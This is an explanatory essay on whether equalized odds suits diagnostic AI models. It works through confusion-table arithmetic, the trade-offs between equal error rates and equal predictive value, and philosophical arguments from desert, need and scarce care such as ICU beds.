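# Why equalized odds may be a poor fairness criterion when the class label is a medical diagnosis

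## What equalized odds requires of a diagnostic model

Equalized odds is a statistical test of fairness for classifiers, which are models that sort people into two classes, such as ill and well. A classifier passes if, in every demographic group, it correctly identifies the same share of people who are in the positive class (here, the ill) and wrongly flags the same share of people who are not. Three computer scientists proposed the test in 2016, using examples from lending, college admission and job promotion. Medical researchers have since used it to judge models that estimate whether a patient has a disease, but it is much less clear whether the test suits this purpose.

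### From risk score to error table

A diagnostic model learns from the records of past patients. Each record includes a *label*, the outcome the model learns to predict, which here is the presence (Y = 1) or absence (Y = 0) of a disease. For a new patient, the model usually returns a *risk score*, S, which is the probability of disease it assigns to that patient. Someone then chooses a *decision threshold*, and the model flags patients who score above it (Ŷ = 1) for a further test or treatment. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the disease but also flags more who don't.

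Once the true labels are known, every patient falls into one of four cells. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, illustrate them with a screening test for a heart disorder in 1,000 people, 200 of whom have it:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives | 200 |
| Does not have it | 100 false positives | 700 true negatives | 800 |

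The *prevalence*, or base rate, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The rows give the two rates used in equalized odds. The *true positive rate*, called sensitivity in medicine, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. It equals one minus the specificity, which is the share of healthy people who test negative.

The columns group people by test result rather than by disease status. Of the 260 people with a positive result, 160 have the disease, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is 61.5%. Of the 740 with a negative result, 700 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 94.6%. Much of the disagreement over fairness criteria is about whether to compare groups along the rows or down the columns.

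A doctor who sees a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability, the positive predictive value, changes with prevalence even when the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fazilati and colleagues calculate that when prevalence is 10%, about 64% of positive results are correct for a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Even if sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, only 33% of positive results are correct when one person in 200 has the disease.

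### Equal flags, equal errors

To judge fairness from such figures, one splits the patients by a sensitive attribute, A, such as sex or ethnicity, and compares the groups' tables. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review of the clinical literature, defines a fairness metric as a measure of how far a model's output discriminates against individuals or groups, "based on a given notion of fairness". The quoted phrase matters because notions of fairness differ a good deal.

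*Demographic parity* is the simplest. The model must flag the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity is an awkward fit for medicine because its formula does not include the label. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, points out that multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men. A model that flagged equal shares of both sexes would have to miss some women who have the disease or wrongly flag some men who do not. For this reason, health researchers seldom use demographic parity.

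Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had already made a similar complaint about lending. If one group defaults more often than another, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every default correctly, and it is hard to see how such a model could be discriminatory. They also objected that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, because a lender could satisfy it by accepting well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another at the same rate. This can happen without malice if the lender has too little data on one of the groups.

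Their remedy was to compare only people who share the same true label. *Equalized odds* holds when the flag is independent of group membership, conditional on the label, which one writes as Ŷ ⟂ A | Y. With two classes this comes to a pair of equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation equalizes true positive rates and the lower one equalizes false positive rates. A model may still flag more people in one group than in another, but only because more people in that group have the outcome. A perfect predictor always meets the criterion. A lender who predicts well for the majority and badly for a minority does not meet it, and so has a reason to collect better data on the minority. Hardt and colleagues saw it as a merit that the criterion shifts the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group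 to the decision maker. They also supplied a method for adjusting a finished model so that it meets the criterion.

The same paper introduced a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues treated Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one in every group. In a diagnostic model, Y = 1 normally means that the person is ill, so equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, with patients who have the disease equally likely to be detected in every group. Gao and colleagues suggest it for cases where a missed diagnosis does the most harm.

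Equalized odds, as stated so far, concerns flags at one threshold. *Separation* extends it to the risk score itself:

S ⟂ A | Y

A score satisfies separation if it has the same distribution in every group among people with the disease, and likewise among people without it. Any single threshold applied to everyone then produces equalized odds. Equalized odds at one threshold does not imply separation, because a model can have equal error rates at a threshold of 10% and unequal ones at 15%.

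### Equal meaning of a result

A patient who has just received a result does not know the true label. For that patient, and for the doctor, a natural demand is that the result should mean the same thing whoever receives it. *Predictive parity* applies this demand to flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as an equal positive predictive value in each group:

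P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

*Calibration within groups* applies it to scores. In each group, of the patients to whom the model assigns a risk of 10%, 10% should have the disease, and so on for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason to want risk scores to be calibrated within each group. If a score of 10% corresponded to a real risk of 5% in men and 15% in women, anyone using the score would have a clear incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently.

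*Sufficiency* is a slightly weaker condition than calibration. It requires that patients with the same score have the same chance of disease whatever their group (Y ⟂ A | S), but the score need not equal that chance. For example, a model that gives a score of 10% to patients whose actual chance of disease is 15% in every group satisfies sufficiency but not calibration. Relabelling the scores would make it calibrated.

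A calibrated score need not give predictive parity, as Chouldechova notes. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and most of the flagged patients in one group have scores near 12% while most of those in the other have scores near 60%. Even if every score is exactly right, flagged patients in the second group are much more likely to have the disease, and the flag doesn't show this because it records only that a patient's score is above the threshold.

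The names of these criteria vary more than their formulas. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the condition this report calls sufficiency. The survey *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives "positive predictive value parity" as another name for equal opportunity, although its equation compares true positive rates. Checking which probability a study compares is safer than relying on the name it uses.

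### Why the demands conflict

When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect test generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across the groups, though both seem like properties a fair test should have.

The reason lies in how the four cells fit together. Let p be the prevalence in a group, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. As a share of the whole group, true positives come to p × TPR and false positives to (1 − p) × FPR. Among flagged patients, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV, simply by the definition of predictive value. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova published (she writes 1 − FNR, one minus the false negative rate, for TPR):

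FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR. Then only the factor p / (1 − p), the odds of having the disease, can differ between them, and if it differs the false positive rates must differ too. Take two groups of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and a model that finds 80% of cases in both and whose flags are right half the time in both:

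| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| True positives (80% of them) | 80 | 160 |
| False positives (as many again, since PPV is 50%) | 80 | 160 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 80 / 900 = 8.9% | 160 / 800 = 20% |

A healthy member of group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy member of group A, so the model is unfair to group B by the standard of equalized odds. Yet in both groups, a flagged person has a one-in-two chance of having the disease, and an ill person has the same chance of being detected.

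Now suppose that the false positive rate in group B were also 8.9%, with sensitivity still at 80%. The model would satisfy equalized odds. Group B would have 160 true positives and about 71 false positives, so the predictive value of a flag would be 69% in group B, against 50% in group A. Unless the two groups have the same prevalence, any model that catches some cases and raises some false alarms must differ between them in either its error rates or its predictive values.

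Chouldechova wrote about predicting crime rather than disease. ProPublica had examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that the score's predictive values were equal for the two groups. In the Florida data at issue, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, and with base rates that far apart, a score with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates.

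Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for risk scores that does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions, which are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for ill people, and equal average scores across groups for healthy people. The last two are weaker than separation, which equalizes whole score distributions and not only averages. They showed that all three conditions can hold together only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

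The arithmetic is short. Let m₁ be the average score of the ill and m₀ the average score of the healthy. The average score of a whole group is then p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and calibration forces that average to equal p. Rearranged, this becomes

p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁)

If two groups have the same m₁ and m₀, the right-hand side is the same for both, and so is the prevalence. The equation does not determine the prevalence only when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, that is, when the model gives every ill person a score of 100% and every healthy person a score of 0%.

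Their paper ends with a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any test that estimates the probability of being a carrier must have at least one of three problems: its estimates are skewed upward or downward for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get a higher average score than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get a higher average score than carriers of the other. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that unequal base rates are enough to produce this result, in medicine or elsewhere. Allowing small violations helps little, because avoiding all three problems even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

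In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett (2025) measured how far a predictor departs from separation and from sufficiency. They found that when the data reveal a person's group, the trade-off is continuous, so a designer can give up a little of one to get closer to the other. They also identified a few unusual settings in which the two are fully compatible. For an ordinary diagnostic model and a disease whose prevalence differs between groups, though, someone has to decide whether separation or sufficiency matters more.

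### Equalized odds in medical research

Many medical researchers use equal error rates as their measure of fairness. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) reports that work on clinical prediction most often defines fairness as equal opportunity or equalized odds. Gao and colleagues also describe criteria of this kind as widely used in health. One of their examples is rapid COVID-19 screening tools for emergency departments, which Yang and colleagues assessed by equalized odds. Unequal false negative rates would have left some groups without adequate monitoring, and unequal false positive rates would have sent some groups for more unnecessary tests.

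In the TRIAGE framework, published in February 2026, Fazilati and colleagues adopt equalized odds as their operational definition of fairness for diagnostic AI. In their example, a model violates it if it systematically overlooks ill patients from one demographic group or wrongly marks that group's healthy members as high-risk. They recommend other measures, including calibration, for other purposes.

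Some studies use more than one fairness criterion. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025), for example, compared a model's performance across gender and ethnicity by both equalized odds and predictive parity. Reporting both is a sensible way to describe a model, since they measure different things, but a realistic model will fail at least one of them when prevalence differs between the groups.

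Equalized odds is a leading choice among researchers who measure fairness, but many researchers who build clinical models do not measure fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 high-impact articles, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

The mathematics of equalized odds is the same for loans and diagnoses, so one might reasonably assume that a criterion designed for loans also suits disease. Hardt and colleagues called the criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of label, prediction and group. If "repays the loan" becomes "has the disease" and the counts stay the same, the result is the same. Any reason to regard equal error rates as fair must therefore come from outside the formula, from what the label means and how being flagged affects the patient.

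Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) state in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that equalized odds assumes people in different groups who share the same true label are, on average, equally deserving of the prediction. This is at least plausible for loan applicants who would all repay. Weerts and colleagues contrast this case with a model that selects people for preventive treatment against a deadly disease, where the treatment has severe side effects. Being selected helps a patient who would fall ill and harms one who would not. People who share a diagnosis may also have a claim to equal care based on medical need, which has little to do with what they deserve. Equal error rates may therefore not express fairness when the label is a diagnosis.

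## Deciding what the label says about the person

Two applicants who would both repay a loan have, on the lender's own terms, an equal claim to one. Two people who both have diabetes share a fact about their bodies, but it is less obvious what that fact entitles them to.

*Fair equality of chances*, a theory of fairness for decisions that rely on statistical prediction, offers a compact way to set out the question. One names the feature J that justifies treating people differently, and the advantage U that is at stake. A procedure is then fair if people with the same J can expect the same U, whatever their group A:

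E(U | J = j, A = a) = E(U | J = j, A = b)

The formula becomes equalized odds if J is the true label and U is a positive decision, and equal predictive value if J is the decision and U is the true label. Equalized odds is the natural reading in hiring, since the ability to do a job well justifies an offer and an offer is worth having. But among patients who receive chemotherapy, only those with cancer stand to gain, so equal predictive value is at least as natural a reading in medicine.

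Equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, is fair if people with the same label deserve the same prediction. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the conventional view that merit depends on what people do. On that view, having a tumour or not having one doesn't make a person more or less deserving. A positive prediction is also not a reward, since it helps a patient only if it is true. What patients deserve therefore cannot justify equal error rates in diagnosis.

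The names of the criteria can hide this. Weerts and colleagues explain that in political philosophy, equality of opportunity concerns social positions. Anyone with the relevant attributes may apply, and selectors must judge applicants on those attributes alone. More demanding versions add that everyone should have a real chance to become qualified. Patients do not apply for a diagnosis, and hospitals do not award one to the best qualified. Hertweck and colleagues warn that technical terms borrowed from everyday speech can give a formula moral weight that nobody has argued for.

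None of this refutes equalized odds. The criterion already compares ill people with other ill people, who normally benefit from a positive prediction. The argument removes one reason for equalizing error rates, but another reason, such as medical need, could still justify it.

### Three decisions compared

Hertweck and colleagues asked when demographic parity, the requirement that a model flag an equal share of every group, is morally justified. They thought the answer depended partly on where a difference between groups comes from, so they traced it through four stages. *Potential* is what a person could become, given their endowments at birth. *Actual traits* are the traits the person develops from that potential. *Measurements* are the data used to represent those traits, and *predictions* are the model's output. Weerts and colleagues added a fifth stage, *utility*, the good or harm a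 prediction does to the person it is about.

Groups can come to differ at every step. Suppose two groups are equally prone to a disease at birth, but one lives mostly in areas with few shops selling affordable, nutritious food, and so falls ill more often. Hertweck and colleagues call such effects of circumstance *life's bias*. If doctors have overlooked the disease more often in that group, the records understate how common it is there, which is *measurement bias*. The model may also be less accurate for the group (*technical bias*), and a needless treatment may do more damage to people already in poor health (*unequal utility*).

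Weerts and colleagues work through three simplified cases:

| | Job selection | Lending | Disease detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Whether the candidate has the qualities of a high performer, judging by past appraisal scores | Whether the applicant would default within a year | Whether the person has, or will get, a deadly disease |
| What a positive prediction brings | An interview | A loan | Preventive treatment with severe side effects |
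| Whom it helps | Every candidate, by assumption | Applicants who would repay | Patients who have the disease |
| Whom it harms | Nobody | Applicants who would default | Patients who do not have it |

In job selection, all candidates are qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so counting interviews is a way to compare how groups fare. In disease detection, some positive predictions do harm, so counting them is much less informative.

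A loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it, so a positive prediction helps the borrower only if it is true. Diagnosis shares this feature with lending, which was one of the original examples in favour of equalized odds. The two differ in merit, because repaying a loan is something a person does and a record of it can earn them a claim to credit, while nobody earns anything by having a disease.

The three cases also differ in how a decision maker should respond to past injustice. Hertweck and colleagues consider the rule that demographic parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential and either biased measurement or unjust life's bias has since produced a difference between them. The rule has some appeal in hiring. One group may have had less money and so fewer chances to take unpaid internships, and an employer can offset that injustice by acting as if it had not happened.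 But Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the rule does not hold in general. It fails in the nutrition example of Weerts and colleagues, where injustice has made one group sicker. The rule calls for equal shares of positive predictions, which would deprive some of that group's members of preventive treatment.

### When unequal error rates are unfair

Equalized odds avoids that mistake because it takes the patient's actual condition into account, but Weerts and colleagues find that it does not always match an equal distribution of benefit and harm. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in each of two groups of 1,000, all needless treatments in one group and all missed diagnoses in the other. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the groups would suffer equally, yet the model would violate equalized odds. The example is artificial because, as they acknowledge, people usually value the two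 mistakes differently. But it shows that groups can have different error rates and still suffer equal harm, and it is hard to see why a patient should care about the rates for their own sake.

They do regard unequal error rates as unfair when the disease is equally common in both groups and the labels are accurate, but the model is worse at telling the ill from the well in one group. This could happen if a disease produces different signs in men and women, and the model's inputs capture mainly the signs found in women. At any threshold, men would then face a lower true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, or both. Patients' actual health does not justify this difference, so the model violates the rule of treating like cases alike.

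If prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect but well-calibrated model will generally have unequal error rates, which do not show that the model serves anyone badly. If the labels are wrong in a way that differs between groups, the error rates measure how well predictions match the records, not whether patients have the disease. Weerts and colleagues rule out using performance measures as a condition of fairness in that situation.

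A different defence of equalized odds applies when injustice has caused the difference in prevalence. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Reuben Binns in which women repay loans less often than men because they are more likely to be single parents. An accurate model will tend to refuse a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men who would have. A lender could equalize the error rates by being more lenient with women, which amounts to treating wrongly refusing a woman as worse than wrongly refusing a man. Weerts and colleagues think a lender could justify this, because people already harmed by injustice have a reason to reject a model that reproduces it. They find a similar argument about pretrial detention in Clinton Castro's *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (2019).

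For loans and detention, this reasoning helps the disadvantaged group, because its members suffer more of the harmful mistakes. For a diagnosis, it can hurt that group. Suppose injustice has made a disease more common in group A. An accurate model with one threshold for everyone will usually flag a larger share of both ill and healthy people in group A than in other groups. To equalize these rates, doctors would have to demand stronger evidence of disease before treating someone from group A, so more of its ill members would go untreated.

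*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which officials use COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, to give money to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. Black defendants had the higher recorded rate of rearrest, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them. Some Black defendants would then miss out on the payment while white defendants at the same risk received it. A diagnosis that leads to useful treatment is more like the payment than detention.

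Weerts and colleagues do not conclude that developers should force error rates to be equal, even where unequal rates are unfair. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a model performs badly for men because its inputs suit women, the gap in error rates is useful evidence of that problem. Adjusting thresholds until the gap closes leaves the inputs unchanged and may only make results worse for women.

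### Who can complain about a wrong prediction

Long thinks that error rates are the wrong place to look for unfairness. Any procedure that relies on predictions exposes people to a risk of error, and a fair one gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed. The decision threshold expresses that weight. In the simplest version, which Long presents as one option among several, one assigns a value V to each of the four possible outcomes. Flagging a person then does more good than harm, on average, if the person's risk is above

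t = (V(TN) − V(FP)) / (V(TN) − V(FP) + V(TP) − V(FN))

Here V(TN) − V(FP) is what a healthy person loses from needless treatment, and V(TP) − V(FN) is what an ill person gains from necessary treatment. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If side effects are three times as harmful in one group, that group's threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. On this view, a difference in how harmful mistakes are can therefore justify separate thresholds. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so a difference in how common the disease is cannot justify them, even though it makes the error rates unequal.

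Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 80% of the Bs are correct. The teacher therefore wrongly gives a B to two of the 20 A papers in section 1 (10%) and four of the 10 A papers in section 2 (40%).

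Filbert, one of the four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because he was in section 2. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher grades both sections in the same way. He can object to the mistake, but he can't claim that his section was treated unfairly. More generally, if a group's higher false positive rate gives none of its members a reason to prefer being in another group, none of them can complain of unfairness, and the unequal rates alone do not make the procedure unfair.

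The point is stronger if the teacher grades section 1 a little more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, of which only 75% are correct. Three of the section's 20 A papers then wrongly get Bs, a rate of 15%. That is still far below the 40% in section 2, but the students in section 1 are now the ones with a grievance. Long discusses false positives and expects the same reasoning to hold for false negatives.

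Loi and colleagues retell the story with Buddhist and Muslim students and describe the true label as the grade that a paper objectively deserves. The example is therefore about what students deserve, where the case for equal error rates ought to be strongest. If Long is right that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves when the label is a grade, it is difficult to see how they could be unfair in themselves when the label records a disease.

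The analogy is weaker in medicine because Filbert's paper would be the same in either section, while a patient might have different symptoms if he belonged to the other group. If a model misses a man's disease because it relies on signs found mainly in women, he would have had a better chance of detection as a woman, so he has a complaint by Long's own test. Weerts and colleagues also regard unequal error rates as unfair in this situation. Long's argument therefore excuses a gap caused by prevalence alone, but not one caused by the model being worse at recognizing the disease in one group. Long does accept that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of some other unfairness and a reason to examine the procedure.

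### Equal need

In medicine, need is a better reason than desert for equal error rates. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that detects a severe disease in 90% of the people who have it in one group and 60% in another. Ill people in the second group have a 40% risk of going undiagnosed and untreated, compared with 10% in the first, although their medical needs are identical.

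Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, give this view a philosophical basis. They follow John Broome, who holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims proportionally. A patient who needs a medical resource has a claim to it, whether or not he or she deserves it. A diagnostic algorithm assesses that need, directly or indirectly, so one that is more accurate for some social groups than for others will lead to an unfair allocation of care. In the formula at the start of this section, need replaces J and care replaces U. If having the disease is the same as needing care, ill people in every group should have the same chance of detection.

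The argument covers only half of equalized odds. Healthy people don't need treatment, but they have a claim not to be treated needlessly, which one might want to protect equally in every group. However, "healthy" here means only "free of this disease", so it includes both people with no symptoms and people with severe chest pain who turn out not to have had a heart attack. Doctors are right to test people with chest pain more often. If a larger share of the healthy people in one group have chest pain, that group's false positive rate will be higher without anyone being wronged.

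Grazioso and colleagues use their example to support equal opportunity, which concerns only true positives. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, also suggest equal opportunity when a disease is more common in some groups of patients than in others. Grote and Keeling would accept different error rates if the resulting harms were equal. For example, a skin cancer model could miss slightly more cancers in Black patients and raise slightly more false alarms in white patients. This condition is hard to meet because a missed cancer is usually much worse than a needless biopsy.

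Having a disease is also a crude measure of how much care someone needs. Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a certain cancer, 50 with an aggressive form and 50 with a slow-growing form. The model finds 45 aggressive and 35 slow-growing cancers in group A, and 35 aggressive and 45 slow-growing cancers in group B. It detects 80% of cases in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Yet it misses 5 aggressive cancers in group A and 15 in group B, so the patients with the most urgent need are three times as likely to be missed in group B.

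People with equally severe disease may benefit differently from treatment. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, object that measures of equality usually rest on the assumption that a treatment suits every group equally well. They call this assumption clearly irrational for a characteristic such as age, which matters in any clinical decision. A slow-growing tumour has the same label in a person of 50 as in a person of 90, but the two people may need different care.

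Disease is also easier to detect in some people than in others. Suppose 90 of every 100 ill people have symptoms in one group and 60 of every 100 in the other. If the model finds every case with symptoms and none without, the detection rates are 90% and 60%, as in the example from Grazioso and colleagues, but an ill person with symptoms is certain to be found in either group. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that more often causes no symptoms in one group and that no available method detects any better.

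To raise the lower rate to 90%, doctors would have to find 30 of the 40 silent cases, but nothing distinguishes these patients from healthy people. In a group of 1,000, of whom 900 are healthy and have no symptoms, doctors would have to treat three-quarters of everyone without symptoms, including 675 healthy people. The patients with silent disease need treatment as much as anyone else does, but they can hardly have a claim to be detected when no method can detect them, and treating people at random would expose hundreds to severe side effects.

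Long suspects that people want to equalize false positive rates partly because they are thinking of lotteries. Suppose the organizers of a caving trip have 120 places and know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to take part. The fair solution is to draw lots, which gives every eligible man and woman the same one-in-five chance of missing out. Doctors who use a diagnostic model do not yet know who is ill. If they did, they would not need the model and, unless treatment were scarce, would have no reason to draw lots.

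A defender of equal error rates can reply that disease is often hidden for unfair reasons. Someone who cannot afford regular check-ups has a sparse medical record, and a model may treat the absence of recorded symptoms as a sign of health. That person is more likely to go undiagnosed than an equally ill person with better access to care. Giving the same score to everyone with the same record does little to help the person who is missed. This is a strong reply, but it depends on why the disease is hard to detect, which cannot be determined from the error rates.

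Hoche and colleagues accept that outcomes may be harder to predict for some patients because of clinical or biological characteristics. They do not consider the resulting differences unfair, but they want developers to document them so that hospitals can, for instance, restrict the use of the model. Liu and colleagues stress that such differences can be hard to separate from bias. They cite studies of breast cancer in Singapore, where Malaysian women had worse outcomes than women of other ethnic groups. Further investigation found that, for cultural reasons, these women were more hesitant to seek examinations and treatment. This delayed their diagnosis, and adjusting a prediction model would not have prevented the delay.

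The argument from need still supports a claim, but only to an equally serious effort at detection. This gives hospitals good reason to compare detection rates across groups among patients whose disease is similarly severe, and to look for the cause if the rates differ. It does not require them to equalize the rates by whatever means. Hospitals can sometimes meet the claim without changing the model. Grote and Keeling point out that when a doctor makes the final decision, a model's inaccuracy matters only through its effect on that decision. If doctors know that a model underestimates risk in one group and allow for it properly, patients can still get the care they need.

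An equally serious effort may also cost more for some groups than for others. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a genetic disease that is unusually common in one population because its members descend from a few founders. They argue that spending more on check-ups and treatment for that population could plausibly be just, because it reduces an inequality for which its members are not responsible. By the same reasoning, if a disease more often causes no noticeable symptoms in one group, a health service has grounds to spend more on developing a test that can detect it in that group.

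## Establishing whether patients compete for the same care

According to the argument from need, equally ill patients are owed an equally serious attempt to find their disease. Whether they are also owed equal error rates depends partly on how much one patient's positive result reduces the care available to others. A surgeon can usually remove a tumour found on a scan without depriving another patient of care, but when a transplant centre gives one patient a kidney, someone else waits longer and may die waiting.

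### Whose interests conflict

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) bases its account of fairness in clinical prediction on this difference. It uses the principle from political philosophy that questions of justice arise when people make claims that may conflict. When people share a goal and only have to find the best way to reach it, other values matter more. To apply the principle to a model, one can ask whether the person it scores would prefer a particular answer even if that answer were wrong.

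A defendant always wants a low score for reoffending, and a loan applicant always wants a high credit score. Paulus and Kent call such predictions *polar*, because one end of the scale is better for the person whether or not the prediction is accurate. But when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, a score that is too low may lead the patient to forgo a useful drug, and one that is too high may mean years of taking a drug for little benefit. Patient and doctor both want an accurate score, so the prediction is *non-polar*.

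Some medical predictions are polar too. Patients want a high score if a hospital uses it to ration something that would help more people than can have it, such as organs, intensive care or places in a disease management programme. They want a low score if a high one leads to involuntary commitment or quarantine. A diagnosis can therefore raise questions of fairness even when treatment is plentiful. In quarantine, for example, the patient's wish to go home conflicts with other people's wish not to catch the disease. A healthy person quarantined by mistake loses freedom for the benefit of others, which is a decent reason to want the risk of that mistake to be the same in every group.

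For non-polar predictions, Paulus and Kent think it is enough for the model to be unbiased, meaning that it performs properly in each group. They think polar predictions also need a test of fairness, but do not say that equalized odds is the right one. They regard all results-based criteria as imperfect and the choice among them as a value judgement.

Both later joined a 14-member panel that turned the distinction into guidelines. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy after a worrying blood test. An estimate that is too high or too low can harm him. The paper's polar examples include antiviral drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors used predictions to decide which high-risk patients qualified for a limited supply.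 The panel also warned against assuming that more care is always good for a group, since overtreatment also does harm.

Sabuncu and colleagues want developers to judge diagnostic models by their accuracy in each group rather than by equal error rates. They limit their argument much as Paulus and Kent do, by excluding the allocation of finite resources, but they also exclude screening. Because screening is not always scarce, their argument covers fewer cases than Paulus and Kent's.

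### Ten beds and twenty patients

Suppose an intensive care unit has ten free beds and twenty patients need one, ten from group A and ten from group B. All twenty are equally sick and would benefit equally. A model allocates the beds. Assume for now that it never gives one to a patient who doesn't need it. Because it detects the illness better in group A, it gives seven beds to that group and three to group B. The true positive rates are 70% and 30%.

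Now suppose that developers improve the model until it recognizes the illness equally well in both groups. What happens to group A depends on whether beds are scarce:

| | Group A patients treated | Group B patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A bed for everyone flagged, original model | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A bed for everyone flagged, improved model | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Only ten beds, original model | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
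| Only ten beds, improved model | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

If there are enough beds, finding four more patients in group B costs group A nothing, and missing them did group A no good. If there are only ten, the numbers treated must satisfy

10 × TPR(A) + 10 × TPR(B) = 10

so the two rates always add up to 100%. Each ill person in group B whom the model overlooks frees a bed for someone in group A. The true positive rates then show how the hospital has divided a good between people with equal claims to it, and a 70:30 split is hard to defend.

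Patients who compete for beds are like the people in Long's caving trip, in which the organizers draw lots for too few places. If twenty people have equal claims to ten beds, a lottery gives each a one-in-two chance and, on average, gives the two groups equal true positive rates.

Scarcity gives less reason to require equal false positive rates, the other half of equalized odds. Suppose the model gives two of the ten beds to people in group A who don't need them, and splits the other eight equally between the ill patients of the two groups. Four of the ten ill patients in each group get a bed, so the true positive rate is 40% in both, but the false positive rate is higher in group A. The two wasted beds harm ill patients in both groups equally. Those patients have good reason to want fewer beds wasted, but little reason to care which group the wasted beds go to. Their claim is therefore closer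 to equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, than to equalized odds.

Hospitals rarely know exactly who needs a bed. Suppose instead that they have accurate risk scores, which give each of 12 patients in group A a 75% chance of needing a bed and each of 18 patients in group B a 50% chance. On average, nine people in each group will need one. If the ten beds go to the patients with the highest scores, group A gets all of them, so an average of 7.5 people in group A who need a bed receive one and nobody in group B does.

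To equalize the true positive rates, the hospital could give four beds to group A and six to group B. Three people in need would then receive a bed in each group, a rate of one in three, but the total across both groups would fall from 7.5 to 6. Patients in group B can reasonably ask for a chance at a bed. Some people would accept the loss to give them that chance, and others would not.

### Rawls and the order of the queue

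Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, offer a philosophical argument for equal rates when care is limited. They start from John Rawls's principle of *fair equality of opportunity*, which they summarize as an equal chance to succeed regardless of background. In health care, they take this to mean that people with similar clinical need should have a similar chance of being correctly prioritized. Separation, which requires the risk score to be independent of group among people with the same outcome, is close to a mathematical version of this principle.

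Wang and colleagues also appeal to Rawls's *difference principle*, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. They treat the sickest patients as the least advantaged and argue that separation helps identify them. They reject demographic parity because equal shares would neglect the sickest people if one group is much sicker than another.

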